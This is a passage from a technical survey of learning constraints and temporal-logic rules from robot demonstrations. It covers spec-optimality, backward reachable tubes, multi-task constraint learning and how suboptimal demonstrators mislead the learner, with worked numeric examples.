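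Suppose the learner knows where A and B are but not the rule, which is "visit A, then B, and don't enter B before A". Two people both finish at 1. The first starts at 0 and walks left to −2, right to 4 and back to 1, which is 11 metres. The second starts at 3 and walks left to −2, right to 4 and back to 1, which is 14 metres.

How much the learner can infer about the rule depends on how good it assumes their plans were. Chou and colleagues define three levels.

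*Discrete feasibility* means only that the plan satisfies the formula. The path still has to be locally optimal for that plan.

*Global optimality* has the same meaning as before, with the formula as the unknown rule.

*Spec-optimality* lies between them and comes with a whole number μ. Take any μ pairs of a proposition and a moment, and reverse the truth value of each, so that a visit becomes a non-visit or the other way round. A demonstration is μ-spec-optimal if, for every such choice, at least one of these is true:

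- the path is still locally optimal without the constraints that those pairs imposed;
- the reversed plan breaks the formula;
- the path doesn't fit the reversed plan, for instance because it runs through the middle of a region that the new plan avoids.

Put simply, the demonstrator didn't go out of her way to enter or avoid a region when the formula gave her no reason to.

| Candidate rule | Shortest path for the first person (he walked 11 m) | Shortest path for the second person (she walked 14 m) | Feasible | Spec-optimal, μ = 1 | Globally optimal |
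|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 1 m | 2 m | yes | no | no |
| Visit A or B | 5 m | 4 m | yes | no | no |
| Visit both or neither | 1 m | 2 m | yes | yes | no |
| Visit both, in any order | 11 m | 10 m | yes | yes | first person only |
| Visit A, then B | 11 m | 14 m | yes | yes | yes |

Both people's walks satisfy all five rules, so feasibility can't eliminate any of them. The first person could have walked from 0 to 4 and back to 1, visiting only B. That takes 7 metres and satisfies both "anything goes" and "visit A or B", so neither can be the rule if he was globally optimal.

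Spec-optimality rejects the same two rules and doesn't require finding the shorter path. If we cross out the demonstrator's visit to A, both rules still hold, and he could have shortened his path by turning back sooner. "Visit both or neither" passes this test because crossing out only one visit breaks it. It fails when μ = 2 because the learner can then cross out both visits at once.

No value of μ separates the last two rules, because both require visiting A and B, and swapping the order of the visits would need a completely different path. Global optimality can separate them, but only by using the second person's path. For the first person, going to A first was the shorter order anyway. The second person started 1 metre from B and walked away from it, which added 4 metres to her path, so she must have had a reason to go to A first.

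Chou and colleagues prove that each stronger assumption leaves the same set of formulas or a smaller one. The middle level, spec-optimality, is practical because it is a finite list of conditions that a solver can handle along with everything else. Enforcing global optimality directly would mean checking that no better trajectory exists, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson explain in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, the journal version of the paper.

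### Proposing formulas and refuting them

To search for a formula, the learner represents it as a graph whose nodes are propositions and operators. "(Eventually A) and (eventually B)" has five nodes: A, B, two "eventually" operators and one "and". The learner also keeps a table of when each part of the formula is true. Suppose a path has five recorded moments and is in A at the second and in B at the fourth. "Eventually A" is then true at the first two moments and false afterwards, "eventually B" is true at the first four, and the whole formula is true at the first two. The path satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first moment. Since the graph and the table consist of yes-or-no entries, a mixed-integer program can search over them and the regions at the same time.

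The search works as follows:

1. Start with formulas of one node.
2. Ask the program for a formula of the current size, with regions, that every demonstration satisfies and every stored violation breaks. The demonstrations must also satisfy the KKT conditions and, optionally, spec-optimality.
3. For each demonstration, look for a trajectory that satisfies the proposed formula but costs less than c/(1 + δ), where c is the demonstration's cost and δ is the known margin of suboptimality.
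4. If there is one, store it as a violation and return to step 2. If there is none for any demonstration, return the formula.
5. If no formula of the current size is left, allow one more node.

The learner again draws inferences from trajectories more efficient than the demonstration, but now looks only for ones that would refute its current guess. In the corridor, it might guess "eventually B" and find the 7-metre path. Storing that path rules out "eventually B", along with "anything goes", "visit A or B" and every other rule the path satisfies.

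Chou and colleagues prove that the search returns the shortest formula that makes every demonstration optimal to within the margin. The proof assumes that the cost function is known, that each demonstration is locally optimal for its plan, that the allowed operators and regions can express the true rule, and that the planner in step 3 always finds a cheaper trajectory if one exists. Their planner doesn't meet the last condition because, for complicated dynamics, it starts from a simplified model and adjusts the result, which can fail. When it misses a cheaper trajectory, the search may stop at a rule that is too weak. Some planners do meet the condition, but they are slower.

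If the cost weights are unknown too, the learner has to choose some, run the whole search and choose again if it fails. There are infinitely many weights to try, so this may never finish.

The shortest formula may also differ from the intended one. In the corridor, "(eventually B) until A" explains both walks with only four nodes, while the true rule takes six. The shorter formula requires a visit to B after A but doesn't forbid visiting B before A as well. In a building where B lies on the way to A, only the true rule would require a detour around B. The preference for short formulas is another prior over rules, and the demonstrations can't justify it.

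### The coffee machine, the arm and the quadrotor

In the first multi-stage test, a simulated point robot had to go to a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The learner was given all the regions. From a demonstration in one floor plan, it learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because that order didn't affect the cost there. Chou and colleagues then added a demonstration from a second floor plan, where the robot had to double back to reach the coffee machine before the goal. The search tried a formula that allowed the three places to be visited in any order, rejected it after finding a lower-cost path that satisfied it, and then tried the correct formula. Both of these formulas and the one learned from the first floor plan have 14 nodes, so the preference for short formulas couldn't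 have decided between them. The learned structure also worked in a third floor plan, an advantage of keeping it separate from the regions.

The cup task was the hardest test of the search. It used a simulated seven-joint arm and six propositions: the tap, the cup, the customer, the level hand, and two distractors (a second cup and a region where the robot could hand the cup over). The learner had two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and rough estimates of the regions. It tried three 11-node formulas, taking about 30 minutes on each.

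- The first required visits to the tap and the cup before the customer, in either order, and a level hand only from the customer onwards.
- The second required a level hand from the grasp onwards, but still allowed the robot to grasp the cup before going to the tap.
- The third was correct.

Only one of the two demonstrations helped refute the second formula, because grasping the cup first would have saved nothing from the other starting position.

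The margin δ was 0.7, so a trajectory counted as a refutation only if its cost was less than 59% of the demonstration's. Because the cost squares each joint movement, making every movement a quarter smaller is enough to meet this threshold. The method would have missed any rule whose violation reduced the cost by less than 41%.

Both demonstrations passed through the hand-over region, yet it doesn't appear in the learned formula. Passing through it didn't make either one less optimal, so no rule was needed to explain it, and the formula had no spare nodes.

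The result depends partly on the operators that Chou and colleagues supplied. They added one for "this before that" and another for "from then on", which are what the true rule needs. Writing "from the grasp onwards, stay level" with only the basic operators takes several more nodes. The search tries short formulas first, so adding an operator makes it more likely to find rules that use that operator.

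The quadrotor had to visit three regions in any order without hitting a building. The learner had to find the rule's structure, the regions and six cost weights, each known only to be between 0.1 and 1. Because the order didn't matter, spec-optimality with μ = 1 was enough, and the learner didn't have to search for lower-cost trajectories. With one demonstration, it mistook one of the three regions for the building. The regions had no labels, and the information that the building stood on the ground wasn't enough to identify it. With two demonstrations the learner found the right structure, and with four it recovered the structure, regions and weights exactly. Solving took 44 minutes.

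These run times are long for formulas of 11 or 12 nodes, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that very long formulas can make them unrealistic. The journal version also includes a physical arm, which learned to deliver soup in an open box without tilting the box, then deliver a second item elsewhere.

Chou and colleagues compared their method with TeLEx, a method by Susmit Jha and colleagues that also learns from positive examples only. TeLEx looks for a formula that the examples satisfy *tightly*, with little room to spare. In the test, a path had to enter a box within eight steps on its way to a goal. The formula's structure and one edge of the box were given, and the other three edges were unknown. The optimality-based method recovered the box exactly. TeLEx returned different boxes on different runs, all of them tight, and had no basis for choosing between them. It doesn't use the path's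 detour, which here showed where the box was. This was a single toy problem in which the demonstrator was in fact minimising path length, so it shows what the assumption adds when it is true.

### Rules that are hard to satisfy by accident

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer rules about order without a cost function. Their method also allows for actions with uncertain results, so a demonstrator may fail through bad luck.

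Their example is a robot on a grid that has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before charging. Even without the drying rule, a learned reward has the same weakness as the penalties in the first section. It led the robot safely to a charger, but when they removed one charging tile from the map, the highest-reward path went through the lava. The drying rule is harder still, because a reward that depends only on the current tile can't take into account whether the robot is wet. Specifications are also easy to combine. Joining two with "and" means the robot has to satisfy both, whereas the effect of adding two rewards depends on their relative sizes.

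The method compares two numbers for each candidate rule: the share a of the demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability q that random actions would satisfy it. If k of N demonstrations satisfy the rule, its weight is

(a/q)^k × ((1 − a)/(1 − q))^(N − k), with a = k/N.

The method excludes rules that the demonstrator satisfied less often than would be expected by chance. The method's formula follows from a maximum-entropy likelihood in which satisfying the rule takes the place of having a low cost.

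With five demonstrations, a rule that all five satisfy, and that random actions satisfy half the time, has a weight of 2^5 = 32. If random actions satisfy it only a tenth of the time, the weight is 100,000. If one of the five demonstrations then violates the rule, the weight drops to about 910, still far above 32. The search by Chou and colleagues would have eliminated the rule after that one violation.

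Taken alone, this weight favours the trivial rule that allows only the demonstrated behaviour, because random actions almost never satisfy that rule. Limiting the pool of candidate rules excludes it. In the experiment, a small grammar generated 930 candidates, and the robot started with the rule about charging and lava. Five demonstrations were enough to identify the drying rule exactly, in about 95 seconds.

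The search was fast because it skipped most of the slow calculations. If one rule implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule's weight is at least as high as the other's. The program therefore had to calculate q for only 172 of the candidates.

A learner without a cost function can't be misled by a wrong one, but it also can't recognise when a visit added no cost. For example, random movements would rarely reach the arm's hand-over region, so under this model the two demonstrations that passed through it would count as evidence for a rule requiring the visit.

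### Searching for formulas while training a policy

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, combine temporal logic with inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The name stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. The reward is known, and the method alternates between two steps:

1. Search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the learner's own earlier trajectories break. A genetic algorithm does this by swapping and altering parts of existing formulas, with a penalty for large ones.
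2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying the new formula. The policy's state includes a record of how much of the formula it has completed, so it can follow rules about the past.

The method returns the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator. It needs no equations for the dynamics and no list of rule templates, but the genetic search doesn't guarantee the shortest formula or even a correct one. Step 1 is also less strict than the search for trajectories that outperform the demonstrator's, because it treats the learner's earlier trajectories as violations whether or not they earned more reward than the demonstrator's. A permitted alternative could therefore count against the true rule.

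Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table gives results for one learned formula per task in new environments. They counted only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so the figures reflect the quality of the formula and not mistakes by the policy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward (demonstrator = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
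| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Press a roller on the ground only between two points | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping contact | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

For the second task, the learned distances were within about 0.001 of the true ones, but the formula's structure was different. The method found "((eventually blue) until green) until red", which has the same form as the short corridor formula. The learned formula usually enforces the right order, but a path that starts in a red area satisfies it without visiting green or blue.

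The results are weaker when they include the policy's mistakes. On the peg task, the training holes were tilted by up to 10 degrees and the test holes by 45 or 90, and 63.3% of the test runs broke the true rule, though the violations were small on average. Cho and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to counting a run as a failure if it breaks the rule at any moment, and partly to a training method that accepts some violations in exchange for higher reward.

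The five comparison methods did worse. They had violation rates above 85.9% in the new environments, except for one that had a lower rate on the roller task but often got stuck at the start. Three of the five can only learn constraints on single states and actions, so they could not express these rules. The other two also had to learn the reward. The comparison therefore shows that the tasks need memory, but it gives less evidence about whether the tested method is the best way to learn a temporal formula.

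A real robot arm also used the learned peg rule to insert a peg into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. Each hole required up to four hours of further training on the robot, because the rule specifies what the arm must do but not how to move.

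## What optimal demonstrations cannot reveal

Even optimal demonstrations can leave the learner unable to choose between rules. In the five-by-five grid, three candidate unsafe sets remained after four optimal demonstrations. In the first coffee-machine floor plan, the learner missed part of the required order because that part didn't affect the cost. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

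### Why the learner can certify only the edge

Suppose a robot has to get past a square pit four metres wide, and its position changes by at most half a metre between recorded moments. The demonstrator goes round the pit. A path straight across would serve the demonstrator's objective better, so the learner infers that at least one state on that path is unsafe. To certify a particular state as unsafe, the learner would have to know that all the others on the path are safe. At least seven of them are inside the pit, and no demonstrator who obeys the rules will visit any of those, so the learner can't use this path to certify any one state as unsafe.

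Chou and colleagues formalized this observation by proving that if consecutive states are never more than Δx apart, every state the learner can certify as unsafe lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set A. To certify that a state x_i on a lower-cost trajectory is unsafe, the learner must know that the states just before and after it are safe, and therefore outside A. Since x_i is inside A and at most Δx from a state outside it, the boundary is at most Δx away.

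For the pit, this leaves a strip half a metre wide along the inside edge. The strip covers 7 of the 16 square metres, or 44%. If the robot moves in steps of 10 centimetres, the strip shrinks to about 10% of the pit. In continuous time, only the boundary is left, which has no area.

A path can't reach the middle of the pit without first crossing the edge, so an unsafe edge is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided every path through the middle. She would behave the same way if the pit were a lawn with a fence around it.

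If the learner has certified the whole strip, not knowing about the middle does little harm to a robot that starts outside and moves in the same small steps. A robot with longer steps could step over the strip and land in the middle. The learner can certify at most this strip, and often certifies much less.

The theorem doesn't apply if the shape is known, for example to be a box. But the learner's conclusions about the middle then come from the assumed shape, and the demonstrations can't confirm them.

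The robot's dynamics can shrink the certifiable strip further. A tram can take only one path from one stop to the next, so the learner has no alternative to consider. Chou and colleagues show that the learner can find a better trajectory only if the dynamics allow at least one state of the demonstration to change.

### Rules that cost the demonstrator nothing

Suppose a woman who wants to walk as little as possible follows a straight towpath beside a canal. Any detour through the canal would be longer, so she would have taken the same path if the canal had been a meadow. The learner can therefore infer that the towpath is safe, but it learns nothing about the water. For the same reason, the learner couldn't certify the cells along the long straight edges of the U-shaped obstacle.

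If she later walks 200 metres to a bridge to reach the opposite bank, she passes up a much shorter path through the water. The learner can now infer that something on that path is forbidden.

In general, a learner can infer a rule from an optimal demonstration only if the demonstrator would have had a better trajectory without the rule. Whether a rule meets this condition does not depend on how important it is. For example, if a cellar has an open shaft but none of the demonstrator's errands leads through the cellar, her paths will be the same with or without a rule against going there.

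A different cost function can make the same walk informative. Suppose the woman is pushing a heavy cart and wants to save effort, and the ground on the canal side of the path looks much smoother. Staying on the rough path now takes extra effort at every step, so every step is evidence of a rule. Chou and colleagues suggest studying which cost functions reveal the most about constraints.

A rule can also forbid one of two equally short routes. A learner that looks for strictly shorter trajectories gets no evidence of such a rule, however often the demonstrator takes the permitted route. Under soft optimality, ten trips by the same route would multiply the odds that the other is closed by 1,024, because the demonstrator would take each route half the time if both were open.

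### When an underestimate is dangerous

A learned unsafe set is a *conservative estimate* if it lies entirely inside the true one, so the learner never certifies a safe state as unsafe. Chou and colleagues give conditions that guarantee this. In discrete time, it is enough for the unsafe set to be at least Δx thick, which means that a point Δx straight inward from anywhere on its boundary is still in the set. This excludes walls so thin that the robot could cross them in a single time step.

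For a robot that moves continuously, the certified set stays within the true one if every grid cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe and the program checks at least one moment of each trajectory in every cell it crosses. If the program skips cells, as it did with Dubins' car, the certified set may extend beyond the true one by as much as the robot can travel during the sampled segment.

The same bound works for rules about features if we multiply it by the fastest rate at which the feature can change. Suppose the certified set could be off by 3 metres on the ground, and the slope changes by at most 0.01 per metre. The learned slope limit could then be off by 0.03. If the true limit is 0.05, the learner might certify slopes down to 0.02 as unsafe.

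A conservative estimate of the unsafe set includes only states that are unsafe, but it may miss many of them. If a motion planner treats everything outside the estimate as free, it can send the robot into the pit between two certified unsafe cells. To avoid accidents, the planner has to stay inside the certified *safe* set instead. That set is also an underestimate, but leaving out safe states makes the planner more cautious.

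### States from which it is too late to stop

So far, we have called a state unsafe if being in it breaks the rule. But a fast car can be unable to avoid a crash well before it hits anything. Suppose a driver is heading for a tree at 20 metres per second on a road too narrow to steer around it. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still going that fast 20 metres from the tree, the car can't stop in time.

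The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has already hit the tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and all the states from which the car can no longer avoid hitting the tree. If wind or ice can push the car, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force a crash. A state includes the car's speed, so a car 20 metres from the tree can still avoid it at 10 metres per second but not at 20.

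Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that "stay out of the failure set" and "stay out of the tube" lead to the same optimal behaviour. A driver who never crashes never enters the tube, because entering it would lead to a crash, and a driver who stays out of the tube never crashes, because the tube includes the failure set. Even perfect demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the driver has in mind.

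They also prove that an idealised form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning returns the tube. The argument goes as follows:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that is partly random, so it visits every state with some probability.
2. The expert, who is also partly random, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it.
3. The learner trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)), where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner's policy and the expert visit it.
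4. This score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the tube.

The second step is a strong assumption, since real experts never visit many safe states, and the classifier would forbid those too. The proof also treats a crash as certain once the car is in the tube. With random gusts of wind, this is true only if the expert prepares for the worst gusts, because otherwise she may pass through the edge of the tube without crashing.

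The result depends on how the learner treats states that no demonstrator visits. Chou and colleagues' integer program would leave the state 20 metres from the tree undecided, because the true failure set fits the data and doesn't contain that state.

Qadri and colleagues tested their claim on two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. A disturbance could push either car at a speed of up to 0.6 in each of two directions. The agile car could reverse at 0.9, but the other could reverse at only 0.1, so it couldn't resist the disturbance when it faced the obstacle at close range. The learner used demonstrations with about 200 combinations of start and goal. For comparison, the researchers computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states.

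The less agile car had the larger tube, and the constraint learned from each car looked much like that car's tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to places that the experts hardly visited. This supporting evidence comes from one simple system. Earlier work may have paid little attention to the difference between the tube and the failure set because many earlier experiments used agile robots, for which the two are almost the same.

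### Giving the rule to a different robot

If the learned constraint is a tube, it depends on the brakes and steering of the demonstrator's vehicle as well as on where the tree is. This qualifies the earlier point that prohibitions carry over between agents.

Suppose a lorry can slow by at most 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A car that learns from the lorry will start braking 50 metres from the tree, although it could wait until 25 metres. The car is safe but needlessly slow, and in a narrow space the same caution could leave it with no permitted path.

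In the other direction, the car's constraint permits a speed of 20 metres per second at 30 metres from the tree. A lorry in that state will crash. A planner that looks far enough ahead will predict that the lorry is going to enter the forbidden region and will brake in time, but one that only checks whether the current state is permitted will not.

Qadri and colleagues argue that a clumsy robot also becomes too cautious when it learns from a moderately agile one, because it keeps its distance from a region that is already larger than the failure set. This doesn't seem to follow from their assumption that the clumsier robot's tube contains the other's. A lorry that brakes 50 metres from the tree has slowed to about 14 metres per second with 25 metres left, and a car at that speed needs only 12.5 metres to stop. The lorry never enters the car's tube while braking, so having to avoid that tube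 doesn't make it brake any earlier. The unnecessary caution arises when a robot learns from one that is clumsier, or clumsier in some respects.

They propose recovering the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the car and the lorry, this would return the car's tube, because the lorry's tube contains it. The proposal would therefore work best with at least one very agile robot, or with robots that have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that steers well. Another option is to define the constraint over features that don't depend on the dynamics.

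### Different tasks that share one constraint

The walk to the bridge revealed something about the canal that the walk along the towpath could not. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method based on such differences between tasks. Its example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up.

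With only one task, a partly random learner visits many states that the expert doesn't, and the constraint that best separates the two forbids all of them. Kim and colleagues call such a constraint overly conservative, meaning that it forbids too much. (Chou and colleagues use the word for an unsafe set that is too small.) Their remedy is to learn one constraint from many tasks, each with its own known reward. They describe this as a game in which one player chooses policies and the other chooses the constraint:

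1. For each task k, train a policy π_k that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Among the constraints that all the experts satisfy, choose the c that maximises the sum over tasks of J(π_k, c) − J(π_E,k, c). Here J is the total constraint cost that a policy can expect to accumulate, and π_E,k is the expert for task k.
3. Repeat, with a term that keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly between rounds.

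One expert may avoid a state that another passes through, and a constraint that forbids that state then scores badly in the second step. Each task also has its own multiplier, so the same constraint can affect one task strongly and another weakly. A single fixed penalty can't vary by task, as in the valve example, where the ideal setting changed.

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. They gave the learner the right kind of rule, a straight-line limit on either speed or position. After ten rounds, the error in the learned limit was 0.006 for speed (the true limit was 0.75) and 0.000 for position. Their version of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. They had replaced that method's sampler with reinforcement learning and its integer program with a regression, because trajectories of 1,000 steps in 30 dimensions are too large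 for the original sampler. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how the original method performs on smaller problems.

The multi-task test used a maze with walls that the robot could walk through at a penalty of 1 per step. Ten experts each had a different goal, and the learner never saw the true walls. After one round, its policies matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten tasks, and with more rounds it recovered most of the maze. A network trained on a single task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Taking the average or maximum of ten separately trained networks also failed, because each network marked everywhere its expert hadn't visited as forbidden.

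The maze was a fairly easy test of planning, because the learner searched for routes on a ten-by-ten grid and had ready-made controllers for walking in each direction. Varying the tasks also helps reveal only the rules that affect those tasks. If removing a wall would not have shortened any of the ten routes, the demonstrations can't show that the wall is there.

### How many tasks are enough

Recovering a constraint everywhere would take many tasks. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, the constraint is a list of |S| × |A| costs, and an expert whose total cost reaches the permitted limit gives one equation about them. Kim and colleagues conclude that |S| × |A| distinct experts would determine the constraint up to its scale, if each reaches the limit and none is a mixture of the others. For a six-by-six grid with four actions, that is 144 experts.

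Even this count is optimistic, because some constraints are written differently but permit exactly the same behaviour. In the fuel example, no demonstration under the original cap could show whether the costs were 5 and 2 or 9 and 0.

Kim and colleagues consider complete recovery unnecessary, since a robot needs to know a rule only where its tasks give it a reason to go. They prove a weaker guarantee, which assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint are, on average, almost as safe and successful as the experts on new tasks.

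The required number of tasks grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints and quickly with the desired accuracy. The formula gives about 2,100 tasks for choosing among 1,000 candidates with 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1 per step. The maze had only ten tasks, so the guarantee explains little of its good result. The average error can also be low even if a rare task leads somewhere the demonstrations didn't go and turns out badly.

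### What an active constraint hides about the reward

All this assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour study the opposite problem in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward.

In one of their examples, a softly optimal expert chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. She would choose the second 88% of the time, but a rule limits her to 75%, so she chooses it exactly that often. She would do the same if its reward were anything above about 1.1. If the limit later rises to 90%, she will choose the second action 88% of the time, but a learner that inferred a reward of 1.1 predicts 75%, and one that inferred a reward of 10 predicts 90%.

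Without constraints, soft optimality determines the reward up to *potential shaping*, which gives a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving, so that every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when constraints are active, the reward is generally not determined even up to potential shaping. They also prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to slightly different dynamics and to any new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

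Their remedy is to restrict the possible rewards beforehand to combinations of a few features that can't reproduce either potential shaping or the cost of the constraint. Anyone who knows the dynamics can check whether a set of features meets this condition. The result also supports Chaubey and colleagues' decision to estimate the cost from the parts of a demonstration where no constraint is active.

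### Using the learned set as a safety filter

For keeping one particular robot safe, the tube is more useful than the failure set. A *control barrier function* B gives each state a number that is zero or more in the region where the robot should stay. The robot may use only controls u for which

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose B is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α(B) = B. The robot may then approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, at 0.5 when it is half a metre away, and not at all once it gets there. A *safety filter* takes the control that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that meets this condition.

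Such a filter works only if the robot can always meet the condition, so the region where B is zero or more must exclude states from which failure is inevitable. Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a learned constraint to find that region. They use the constraint to label the states in simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, then train a neural network on the labels to serve as B. The table compares this network with one trained the same way on the true labels.

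| System | Collisions, learned labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Dubins' car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

On the first three systems, the learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones. With the single integrator, the constraint also marked distant areas as unsafe because the experts had stayed near the obstacle. The quadrotor, with six state variables and 60 demonstrations, still crashed in about one run in six. Part of the problem was a shortcut Yang and Sibai used to speed up training, and without it the collision rate fell to 9.3%. With two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor collided in 66% and 75% of runs.

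## What goes wrong when the optimality assumption is false

Even optimal demonstrations can leave a rule ambiguous, but suboptimal ones can lead the learner to infer with certainty a rule that doesn't exist. How much harm this does, and whether more demonstrations would correct it, depends on why the demonstrator was suboptimal.

### A wall at ten metres

Suppose a woman parks a trolley in a corridor every evening and wants it as far in as possible. A wall stands 10 metres from the entrance, and she always stops half a metre short of it. The learner infers the wall's position by assuming that she always pushes the trolley right up to it. It therefore estimates that the wall is at 9.5 metres after one evening, and its estimate is the same after a thousand.

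Suppose the learner instead receives N trolley positions drawn at random from the ten safe metres, and assumes only that they are safe. The wall must be beyond the farthest position. The N positions divide the ten metres into N + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the last piece is the gap between the farthest position and the wall. The expected gap is therefore 10/(N + 1) metres.

| Recordings | Error if the learner wrongly assumes she reaches the wall | Expected gap with random safe positions |
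|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 5 m |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 9 | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 19 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 99 | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 999 | 0.5 m | 0.01 m |

The false assumption gives a smaller average error than the random positions only when there are fewer than 19 recordings. A few unlucky draws raise the average error of the random positions, so they already have a better than even chance of coming closer from the 14th recording on. If she stops s metres short, the two methods have the same average error at N = 10/s − 1, which is 99 recordings for a margin of 10 centimetres and only four for a margin of 2 metres. A slightly false assumption can therefore be worth making when recordings are scarce.

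### Four reasons for stopping short

The recordings would look the same if the woman had stopped at 9.5 metres for some other reason, but the learner's options would be different.

| Demonstrator | In the corridor | The learner's usual error | Do more recordings help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | stops short by a different amount each time | invents a rule | yes, unless she sometimes breaks the rule |
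| Habitually cautious | always stops half a metre short | invents a rule | no |
| Ignorant of a better option | thinks a curtain at 9.5 m is the end | invents a rule | only if someone looks behind the curtain |
| Minimising a different cost | wants the trolley under a lamp at 9.5 m | invents or misses a rule | only if the tasks vary |

If she is clumsy and equally likely to stop anywhere from 0 to 1 metre short, a learner that demands an exact fit soon runs into a contradiction. It might infer a wall at 9.4 metres from one evening, then see the trolley reach 9.7 metres on another. A learner that tolerates small misfits puts the wall at the farthest point the trolley has reached. Because her errors vary, her best attempts come close to optimal, and the learner's expected error after N evenings is 1/(N + 1) metres, or 10 centimetres after nine.

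The result is very different if the limit is a painted line instead of a wall, so that her errors can cross it. In this example, she stops anywhere within half a metre of the line, on either side. The learner assumes that she never crosses the line, so it moves its estimate out to the farthest trolley, which is on average at 10.4 metres after nine evenings and 10.49 after 99. The estimate is now too permissive, and more recordings make it worse. She has broken the rule, so the assumption of obedience is false as well as the assumption of optimality.

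Caution is harder to correct because it is consistent. Some caution is rational, for instance if the trolley may roll on after she lets go. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the greedy maximum-likelihood approach to systems with chance outcomes, and its algorithm computes the likelihood of a constraint together with the demonstrator's tolerance for risk. This can account for a margin that protects against a modelled risk, but not for one she leaves so that the cleaner can get past.

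The more recordings the learner gets from an ignorant demonstrator, the more they mislead it. In the earlier example with three routes and β = 3, each trip that doesn't use the best route raises the learner's odds that the route is closed about 20-fold. If the demonstrator has never heard of that route, ten trips make the learner practically certain that it is closed, even though one trip along it by a better-informed person would show that it is open.

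Assuming the wrong cost function can also make the learner miss a real constraint. Suppose the woman pushes the trolley as far as it will go, and a wall stops it at 10 metres. If the learner assumes she wants it under a lamp at 10 metres, it can explain where she stops without inferring a wall. Another thousand evenings with the lamp in the same place would not expose the mistake, but moving the lamp would, because she would still park against the wall. Learning the cost function and the constraint together can help, but only if the cost functions the learner considers include the true one.

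The usual training loop for inverse constrained reinforcement learning has no step that could detect a constraint the expert wasn't actually following. In Liu and colleagues' grid-world example, the learner forbids part of the direct path because the expert didn't take it. It would forbid the same part if the expert had merely overlooked that path.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* hypothesizes that its own method, given suboptimal demonstrations, would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. A good test would keep the rule and the cost fixed and make the demonstrations worse in measured steps, much as Chaubey and colleagues did with the cost weights.

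### Why behaviour alone can't separate aims from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot work out from the recordings which kind of demonstrator it has. They write about learning rewards, where the unknown is what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and limitations. Applying p to R gives her policy, p(R) = π. They then assume that the learner has perfect knowledge of π, so it can predict everything she does and further recordings of her behaviour would add no information.

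Even so, her behaviour rules out nothing about what she wants, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

The natural reply is that such a planner is absurd and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find three absurd explanations that are very short:

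- She wants nothing, and just happens to act as she does.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and succeeds every time.
- She hates exactly the actions she performs, and always picks the worst one.

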